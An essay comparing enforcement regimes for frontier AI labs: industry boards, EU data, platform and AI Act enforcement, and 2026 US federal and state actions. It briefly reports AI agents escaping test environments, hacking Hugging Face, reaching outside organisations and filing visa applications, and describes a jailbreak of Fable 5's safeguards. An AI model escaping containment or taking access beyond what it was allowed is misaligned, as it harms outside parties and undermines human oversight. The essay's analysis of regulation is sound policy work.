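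Delaying a sanction until it has been reviewed would matter more for AI than for brokers. A broker can usually do only limited further damage during a review, and the SEC can make it repay customers. If a lab can publish a model's weights while it waits for a review, the sanction comes too late to prevent the release.

FINRA and its predecessor have had serious failures. In 1994 a scandal broke over Nasdaq dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring a more diverse governing board, including seats for the public. FINRA created a whistleblower office after the exposure of a huge fraud run by Bernie Madoff, a prominent broker. Thomas also lists unresolved complaints that FINRA is not transparent enough and has a conflict of interest because it spends money from the fines it collects.

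Some members of Congress want to move FINRA's powers to the SEC. Representative Lisa McClain introduced a bill to do so in April 2025. A House subcommittee discussed it at a hearing in 2026, but The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports that it had otherwise made little progress. McClain objects that investors with complaints have to use a private justice system run by the industry. The bill's supporters also say a single regulator would avoid duplication.

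The main practical doubt is whether the SEC has the capacity to take over FINRA's work. FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year, while the SEC lost hundreds of employees in 2025. If Congress moved the work without the fees that pay for it, the SEC would have more firms to police and fewer people for each one. Larry Shumbres, who runs a company that sells technology to financial firms, told The Daily Upside that many in the industry would rather report directly to the SEC, which has fewer rules. That preference suggests that a private board is not always more lenient than a public regulator.

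### The Frontier Model Forum

Every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose work includes coordinating risk management. Thomas points out that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Proposals to turn it into an AI version of FINRA would add all three, but the Forum currently more closely resembles the early Responsible Care programme.

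| Board | Strongest pressure on a member | Main support from outside | Can a company operate without joining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | A low grade and pressure to replace managers | The NRC's power to close plants, and the insurer | Perhaps, but no utility had tried by 2011 |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Expulsion | Little beyond ordinary environmental law | Yes |
| FINRA | A permanent bar | Federal law, the SEC and the courts | No |
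| Frontier Model Forum | Criticism from other members | No comparable support | Yes |

Membership has not stopped labs from weakening their own promises. Thomas writes that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He says OpenAI responded to the same competition by spending less time on safety tests before release.

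In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and the heads of both said that the industry should pace its progress. Later that month, several AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that has no legal force. These commitments may still give outsiders better information, which would make a later sanction easier to impose. But a lab that breaks one faces little beyond bad publicity and its rivals' reaction, unless doing so also violates a law.

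A stronger Forum could copy some of INPO's methods without a new law. It could grade its members, present the grades to all their chief executives together, and ask insurers to set premiums accordingly. With so few members, it could inspect each one several times a year.

An AI industry board would find it harder to copy INPO's use of inspectors borrowed from other utilities. The Deepwater Horizon commission observed that nuclear plants used a small number of known designs, whereas oil companies feared that inspectors from competitors would see confidential technology. American utilities in the 1980s also mostly served their own regions and did not compete for customers. AI labs compete directly, and an engineer from one lab who spent two weeks inside another could learn a great deal about how it trains its models. Permanent staff with strict limits on their later employment would be safer,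 although a board would struggle to keep their knowledge up to date.

A board also needs some independence from its members' political interests. Ellis, a former president of INPO, lists its exclusive focus on nuclear safety among the reasons for its success. By contrast, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, spent years before the Deepwater Horizon spill persuading the government not to require companies to have a complete safety management system. If the same organisation lobbies for the labs and inspects them, its staff may hesitate to publish findings that would strengthen the case for regulation.

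### What one lab could do to another

A lab can also act against a rival without an industry board. It might withdraw from a shared pledge, publish evidence of the rival's conduct, or stop cooperating with the rival or providing it with services.

Withdrawing from a pledge hurts a rival only if the rival benefits from the pledge. Both firms in the pacing model do, so a threat to resume racing can deter them. A lab that doesn't take the danger seriously will hardly care that a careful competitor has stopped running its tests, and may even welcome the excuse to skip its own. For example, Anthropic's decision to drop its guarantee removed a safeguard without penalising the competitors that had prompted the decision. The public bears much of the extra risk when labs use this sanction.

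Publishing evidence is more promising. If a lab tested a competitor's released model and found that it gives dangerous help with biology, it could tell the public, a safety board or a regulator. The lab wouldn't need anyone else's agreement, and the work would take little time for researchers who already test their own models. But its findings would be suspect because it would gain customers if people believed them. It might also examine its competitors' models far more harshly than its own. An independent evaluator could repeat the test before publication. The published version would have to leave out details that could help someone misuse the model.

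Withholding cooperation can do more damage, depending on what one company supplies to another. Labs might stop sharing research with an offending rival, or refuse to sell it computing power or access to their models. Withholding security warnings would be a poor choice, since an attack on the offender could harm its users and give a criminal access to a dangerous model.

A company can also profit by refusing to sell to a rival. Suppose a large lab earns $20 million a year by selling model access to a smaller one, and expects to win $50 million of business if the smaller lab fails. Cutting off access makes the large lab $30 million better off whether or not the smaller one has broken a rule, so the smaller lab has little reason to comply, as in the experiment with paid punishers. A sanction is more credible as a response to unsafe conduct when the punisher loses something by imposing it, the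 rule existed beforehand, and service resumes after the offender fixes the problem.

It is unclear how willing labs would be to punish one another over safety, partly because a lab that accuses others gives them a reason to look for its own violations.

### Antitrust limits

Labs could share the burden of a sanction by imposing it together, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company is usually free to choose its customers and partners, although the law may limit a dominant one. If several competitors agree not to deal with another company, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott, even if the competitors say it is meant to benefit the public.

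In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a sanction of this kind. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone and telegraph lines to a securities dealer outside the exchange. The Court ruled that the exchange's role as a self-regulator did not protect it from antitrust law, because it had not told the dealer why or given him a hearing. An AI board that told its members to cut off a lab would be in a weaker position, because no federal law gives it a comparable role.

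An agreement among labs to release models more slowly limits what customers can buy and may keep prices high. A court might struggle to distinguish it from a cartel, particularly if the labs were ahead and their slower pace made it harder for newcomers to raise money. Labs can reduce the legal risk by making separate public commitments instead of negotiating a joint schedule, but then they can be less sure that the others will follow.

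Legislation could let a board do more without risking antitrust liability. Thomas argues that the law behind FINRA lets it coordinate standards among thousands of competing brokers without creating such liability. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, oil executives wanted similar assurances before joining an oil-industry version of INPO. An antitrust exemption for AI labs would need to be narrow, covering published safety rules but not prices, customers or general business plans. The accused lab should be able to respond to the evidence, and employees of its competitors should not decide the penalty.

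A lab that reported its evidence to a public regulator would avoid many of these difficulties. It wouldn't need its competitors to join in, and officials could check whether the accusation was true before deciding on a penalty. The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom had no power to punish anyone, and the utility didn't act on their complaints, but their report led the NRC to close the plant.

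## Europe's experience with national enforcers and a single central one

In Europe, different regulators would handle a lab's complaint about a rival, depending on the alleged violation. A complaint about misuse of personal data would usually go to the national authority in the country where the rival has its European headquarters, while one about failure to control a dangerous model would go to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU chose national enforcement for its data protection law, which took effect in 2018, and moved towards central enforcement in its later laws on online platforms and AI.

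### How national authorities share a case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. When a company handles data in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU base leads the case:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. Those authorities have four weeks to object, with reasons, to the findings or the proposed penalty.
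3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it sends out a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If it rejects the objection, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. The board normally has one month, or two in complex cases, to reach a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough.
5. The lead authority has one month to issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

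One enforcer has to start the case, and a majority can then correct its proposal. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their main EU base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases.

### The Irish record

In December 2018, the Irish authority began investigating what WhatsApp told people about its use of their data. Two years later, it proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Other authorities objected, and in July 2021 the board told Ireland to raise the fine. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the top of the range it had proposed.

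The board intervened even more strongly in a case about Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States. Ireland proposed to stop the transfers but not to fine Meta, because it considered a fine disproportionate. The board insisted on one, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record under the GDPR.

Ireland depends on technology companies for jobs and tax revenue, much as some American states depended on the banks they examined. This dependence may have made its authority more lenient, but regulators can also disagree in good faith about how large a fine should be. By May 2025, Ireland's fines against large technology companies totaled more than €4 billion. The board had pushed up several of the largest, so the total doesn't show how much Ireland would have fined the companies on its own. Companies can delay payment by going to court, and WhatsApp's challenge was still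 before the EU's courts in early 2026.

Critics complain most about delay. On the GDPR's first day, an Austrian campaign group filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram obtained permission to use people's data for advertising. Ireland issued its final decisions four and a half years later. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, blames slow enforcement on dividing the work among 27 national authorities, some of which critics accuse of being inconsistent and investing too little in staff.

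Majority voting does little to reduce this kind of delay, because the board normally has nothing to vote on until the lead authority produces a draft. The board's power to demand more investigation also caused a dispute. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, the board told the Irish authority to look further into Meta's use of sensitive data. The authority sued, arguing that the board had no power to do this, and lost in January 2025, about two years after the order.

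The GDPR also has an emergency procedure that lets another authority act in its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this procedure in July 2023 to ban Meta from targeting advertisements in ways it considered unlawful. Norway then asked the board for a wider ban, and in October the board told Ireland to impose one across Europe within two weeks.

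Norway thus succeeded as a backup enforcer where the FDIC had failed at Washington Mutual. Its task was easier, however, because Ireland had already found against Meta and anyone could see that the advertising continued. A backup enforcer could not see from outside that an AI lab had skipped an internal safety test.

The EU reformed the procedure in 2025. From April 2027, lead authorities will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. The WhatsApp draft took about 24 months, so it would have needed an extension under the new rules. The deadline may embarrass a slow authority into acting, but an understaffed authority would still need more investigators.

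### Italy's action against OpenAI

OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so it had no lead authority and any national authority could act alone. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. Other European authorities opened inquiries or joined a task force, but none issued a similar order.

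In December 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The suspension led OpenAI to change its product within a month, whereas the fine took 21 months to impose and no longer stood 15 months later. This fits the earlier argument that a contested fine uses far more of an enforcer's capacity than an order to stop. The case also shows that, under the any-one rule, a single authority could obtain changes that the others had not, but could also cut off a whole country's users on its own judgment.

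OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over its European service in February 2024, which made Ireland the lead authority for later conduct. OpenAI may have chosen Dublin for ordinary business reasons, but the move also meant that it faced one lead authority instead of many separate enforcers.

### The Commission as enforcer for large platforms

The Digital Services Act makes the Commission the main enforcer for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only the Commission can enforce their duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks. It shares enforcement of their other duties with the authority in the platform's home country, which can no longer act on a matter once the Commission opens a case on it.

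These duties took effect in August 2023. Christoph recounts that within months the Commission opened a case against X, and then others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year. He argues that platforms nevertheless took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings. He doesn't measure this effect, and the study of American paper mills found that only fines noticeably deterred other mills.

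The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million about two years after opening the case. The WhatsApp case took 33 months. The difference favours central enforcement, but two cases under different laws are weak evidence that it is generally faster.

The Act already applies to some AI products. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, Help Net Security reports.

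### What the Commission can do to an AI lab

The AI Act goes further and gives the Commission exclusive power over the developers of general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models. The law applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to an enforcement guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

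Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and other information from a developer
- evaluate the model itself, with access that can include source code, if the information is insufficient or the model may pose a large-scale risk
- require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations.

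The developer can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can also accept a developer's promise to reduce a risk, make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to settlements in EU competition cases.

Before August, access to models depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the cyber risks of its Mythos model. The reported reason was that the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

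| | GDPR | Digital Services Act, largest platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes fines | Usually the authority where the company has its main EU base | The Commission, for the main duties | The Commission |
| What other authorities can do | Object, and outvote the lead authority | Ask the Commission to act | Ask the Commission to act |
| Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 4% | 6% | 3% |

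Under the AI Act, no one outside the Commission can vote to punish a lab, but several groups can bring concerns to it. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers if they need this for their own work. Businesses that build products on a model can complain about its developer. A scientific panel can alert the Commission's AI Office if a majority of its members agree, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to investigate or order changes.

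### What the 2026 law changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley (2026), mostly postponed rules for other kinds of AI. It also extended the AI Office's responsibilities beyond models to many of the products built on them, which the law calls AI systems.

Under the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, the AI Office alone supervises systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and those that police forces and banks provide.

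For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's EU premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. For models, the Act relies on document requests and access to the model instead. Inspectors who suspected a lab had hidden a failed test might learn more from its staff than from the model.

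A national authority with good reason to suspect one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and explain any refusal. The authority cannot take over the case if it finds the explanation unconvincing, so this right makes inaction more visible but does not provide a backup enforcer.

Under the amendments, regulators should also take account of final penalties that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, which resembles the set-off rule discussed earlier. Officials need the company's consent to use information collected under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse. Two teams within the Commission may therefore have to collect the same documents separately, a milder form of the barrier between Washington Mutual's regulators.

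### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

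According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to developers of highly advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company does not have to reply to a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system. But the Commission can fine the developer of a model for failing to comply with a request, so a lab could not safely ignore one.

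The Commission became more interested in security after two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews reported that both labs had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not confirm it independently. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in a speech that the Office had sent requests about security, but did not name the companies.

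These cases may test the limits of the Commission's authority. The AI Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this prevents the Commission from policing the labs' tests. If they are right, the Commission could punish a lab for the risks of a model it sells but perhaps not for an accident while testing an unreleased one. Changing the exemption would close that gap, but giving a second enforcer the same powers would not.

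None of the steps reported by early December 2026 went beyond asking for information. This fits the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which says the Commission prefers technical talks with developers and reserves formal powers for when talks are not enough. Companies that have signed a voluntary code of practice can expect more trust and fewer requests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not.

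Talks save staff time and may uncover problems that a lab would hide from a prosecutor. But Christoph warns that if early talks produce only vague assurances, labs will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

### Whether trade pressure could stop a case

The GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent of governments. The AI Office has no such independence because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Because most frontier labs are American, a commissioner who wants lower US tariffs could have a reason to delay fining one.

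The United States has applied this kind of pressure openly. Soon after the Commission fined X, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act. In July 2026, the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

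The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite the threat. By September, Google had changed how it displays search results in Europe, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But outsiders cannot see the cases the Commission chose not to open, or how large its fines would have been without the pressure. Requests for information place little burden on a lab, so the AI Office has not yet faced a comparable test.

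Defenders of central enforcement can reply that national enforcers would be easier to pressure. The Commission acts for a market of about 450 million people, while a small country that hosts an American lab risks losing the company's investment and the US government's goodwill. This argument is persuasive if every case goes to one home country, as cases often do under the GDPR, but weaker if several countries can act independently, since a foreign government would have to win over all of them.

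The AI Act relies on outside complaints and court review to check the Commission. The scientific panel can make a danger harder for the Commission to ignore, and the Court of Justice can correct a fine that is too low or too high, but neither can impose the first sanction if the Commission does nothing.

Other laws offer some protection. A data protection authority can pursue a lab that misuses personal data, as Italy's did, and consumer or criminal law may cover some harms. But a lab that skipped its biological weapons tests might break none of those laws. To guard against political pressure in such a case, the EU could move the sanctioning power to an independent agency, or let a group of national authorities act if the Commission misses a deadline.

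### Whether one office has enough people

At the end of July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. The Office covers far more than frontier labs, and the Omnibus has just made it responsible for many AI products.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but the EU still has to approve them in its 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Omnibus says the AI Office must have adequate resources, but this also depends on the budget and doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff.

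Touzet argues that the Office should concentrate its small staff on the few companies that build the most capable models. If all 38 safety staff worked on eight labs, each lab would have fewer than five people watching it, whereas INPO sent about 20 to a single nuclear site. A small team could read a lab's safety reports and question its engineers, but it would struggle to investigate two serious incidents at once while defending a fine in court.

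The AI Office can also draw on outside expertise. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that its scientific panel has 60 independent experts and that it has opened complaint channels for the public, whistleblowers and businesses. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, but giving outsiders access to a model creates a security risk. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, asked the Commission to strengthen the protection of models and the companies' rights of defence in its draft procedure for evaluations and fines.

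The companies could pay for their supervision. The largest platforms already pay an annual supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act. The Omnibus lets the AI Office recover its enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules, while fines go to the general EU budget. The Office therefore doesn't profit from large fines, which avoids the temptation discussed earlier. However, it can recover costs only after finding a violation, whereas a regular fee would also pay for inspections of labs that comply.

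Returning the power to national authorities would probably make the shortage worse, because each would need its own specialists to examine the same few models. National officials can still help, since the Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint experts from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and ask them to carry out inspections on its behalf. This would add capacity while keeping the Commission as the only body that could impose the penalty.

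## The United States record of many enforcers without a common plan

Unlike the EU, the United States has no single office with the power to punish frontier AI developers. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. Federal departments have instead used powers meant for military purchasing, exports and consumer protection. States have passed their own frontier AI laws and have also sued under older, more general laws.

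| Action | Who took it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Anthropic's products in military work | Defense Department | Imposed, with Anthropic still fighting it in court |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Commerce Department | Imposed in June, lifted after less than three weeks |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | White House | Requested, and OpenAI complied |
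| Consumer protection investigation | Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas, but no announced penalty |
| Lawsuits over ChatGPT | Florida and eight other states | Penalties sought, none reported |
| Criminal investigation over ChatGPT | Florida | Opened in April |
| Frontier AI laws | California, New York and Illinois | Only California's main duties in force |
| Demand that labs report incidents | White House task force | No stated penalty for refusing |

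The two heaviest measures both fell on Anthropic, and neither punished it for breaking an AI safety law.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and the two sides could not agree.

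In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and called it a supply chain risk. That label lets the government stop its contractors from using a supplier's products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government made the designation in March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

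Anthropic won the first case. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model.

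Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add more. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

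Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government needed only one of the two designations to survive in court. If each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would survive 75% of the time. The same calculation applies under the any-one rule, except that here a single department held both powers. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the second ruling, but contractors that used Claude for Pentagon work still risked breaking their contracts.

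The Pentagon could have ended its own contract, as any customer may when it dislikes a supplier's terms, without telling other companies what to use. Instead, it imposed a ban that reaches other companies, though not the rest of the federal government, on a company that had criticised it. Adding a second enforcer does nothing to reduce the danger that an agency will use its power this way against a critic.

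### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Next, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both versions of Anthropic's most advanced model. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use.

The government said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. The order required Anthropic to stop all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

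Anthropic objected that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses, then negotiated. In late June, the department let a few approved American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the company introduced another safeguard against jailbreaks, and that the department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

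The Indian Express call this the first major use of export law against AI models themselves, as opposed to chips or other hardware.

### A request to OpenAI

In the last full week of June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Officials cited the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI delayed the wider release and gave the model only to vetted partners.

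This request was not binding. Trump had recently signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models. OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked the idea of the government choosing his customers.

A company that has just seen its closest rival lose two products is likely to take a request seriously, much as American paper mills reacted to a neighbour's fine. But OpenAI may also have agreed that the model needed a careful release, so its compliance doesn't prove that it acted out of fear.

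### Quick to impose and hard to contest

These cases come closer than any fine to the sanction described earlier, which takes little effort to impose and is nearly unlimited. Commerce could take two products off the market without first winning a lawsuit. A lab earning $10 million a day from such products would lose $190 million in 19 days without them, or 190 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation of its frontier AI law.

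The speed is useful because an enforcer needs to act within days if a jailbreak gives the public a powerful hacking tool. The Commission took about two years to fine X, whereas Commerce took less than three weeks to get a new safeguard and a promise to report malicious activity.

It is much harder to judge whether the order was justified. The government did not publish a standard that Fable had failed, so other labs could not tell what would make their own models acceptable. If Anthropic was right that other public models had similar weaknesses, the department either overreacted to a minor flaw or let competitors keep selling equally risky products. An independent test of several models could have settled this.

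The terms for lifting the controls also went beyond the jailbreak to cover Anthropic's future releases. A good safety regulator might ask for the same things, but no frontier AI statute limits what the department can ask for next time, and the department kept the option of reimposing the controls. This left Anthropic in a similar position to the owner of the $100 painting in the earlier example after paying the first $90.

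The Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House all took part in these actions, and they gave different reasons for acting against Anthropic. But all three answer to the president, so the company could not count on one of them to restrain another.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has moved more slowly. It began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

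Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that it plans to subpoena other organisations.

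The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It has sued companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, and it could plausibly argue that a lab that let its agents attack outside websites was similarly careless. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

But consumer law is poorly suited to the skipped biological weapons test in the first section. If the lab told customers it had run the test, the FTC could call that deceptive. If the lab said nothing, the FTC would have to show that releasing an untested model was unfair to consumers, although most of the danger would fall on people who never used it. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can seek penalties if the company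 then violates that order.

The investigation could still matter a great deal, because a subpoena can reach internal messages that a voluntary safety report would leave out.

The White House has started to ask for some of the same information. In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and he wants labs to report incidents promptly (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)).

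His task force has already told companies that reporting incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the report of this demand did not say how officials would check compliance or what would happen to a company that refused. The demand followed news that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. Anthropic itself disclosed the applications to the department. A lab may become less willing to make such disclosures if it can't predict whether the response will be a request for help or another order to suspend its models.

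### Three state frontier laws

States have gone further than Congress in writing rules specifically for frontier AI.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who can sue for violations | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Independent safety audits | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
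| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

All three laws make the largest developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. California's and Illinois's also protect whistleblowers. The American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, supports this approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

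The penalties are small for companies of this size. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compares California's limit of $1 million per violation with New York's limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first-time violator would pay $2 million if both states imposed their maximum, which is far too little to deter a lab in the five-lab example.

The laws may have more effect by producing evidence. If a lab publishes a plan and then ignores it, investigators can compare the plan with the lab's conduct, and an attorney general may be able to treat a false safety promise as consumer fraud. Reports about the plan could also worry customers and insurers.

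Illinois gives its enforcer the most information. From 2028, the attorney general will receive full audit reports, and the public will see a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Developers will also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people could soon die or suffer serious injury. The FDIC lacked this kind of access at Washington Mutual. The experiment in Gujarat suggests the audits will be much less useful if each lab picks and pays its own auditor.

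Illinois's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk takes effect a year before its audit requirement. That order makes some sense, since a prosecutor can often prove a lie with a few documents but needs an expert to judge whether a safety plan is adequate.

The three laws overlap almost completely. Each applies to developers whose models people can use in the state, wherever the company is based, and each uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A developer that hides one incident could therefore violate all three. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* argues that together they amount to a national framework. OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois bill, made a similar point. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a voluntary governance plan designed to fit all three laws.

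The state laws' shared wording keeps the burden on labs low for now, but the laws could diverge. New York lets its Department of Financial Services write further rules, including new reporting duties, while in California the legislature would have to update the law's definitions. Early decisions in California may also influence the other states, because Illinois used California's law as a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out its law will matter across the United States and abroad.

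No fine under the Californian law had been reported by early December 2026. The labs may have complied with its fairly light duties, or the state may have struggled to find violations. The absence of fines alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Attorneys general who did not wait

State attorneys general have been much more active under laws that do not specifically address frontier AI. They can investigate deceptive advertising, unsafe products, discrimination and misuse of personal data, and can demand documents and testimony before suing. Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* calls them the country's leading AI enforcers and notes that many are elected, which encourages them to act on issues voters care about.

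Florida acted first, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, began a criminal investigation in April 2026 into whether ChatGPT had contributed to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In June he also sued OpenAI and Altman. OpenAI has denied that its products were connected with the allegations about the shooting.

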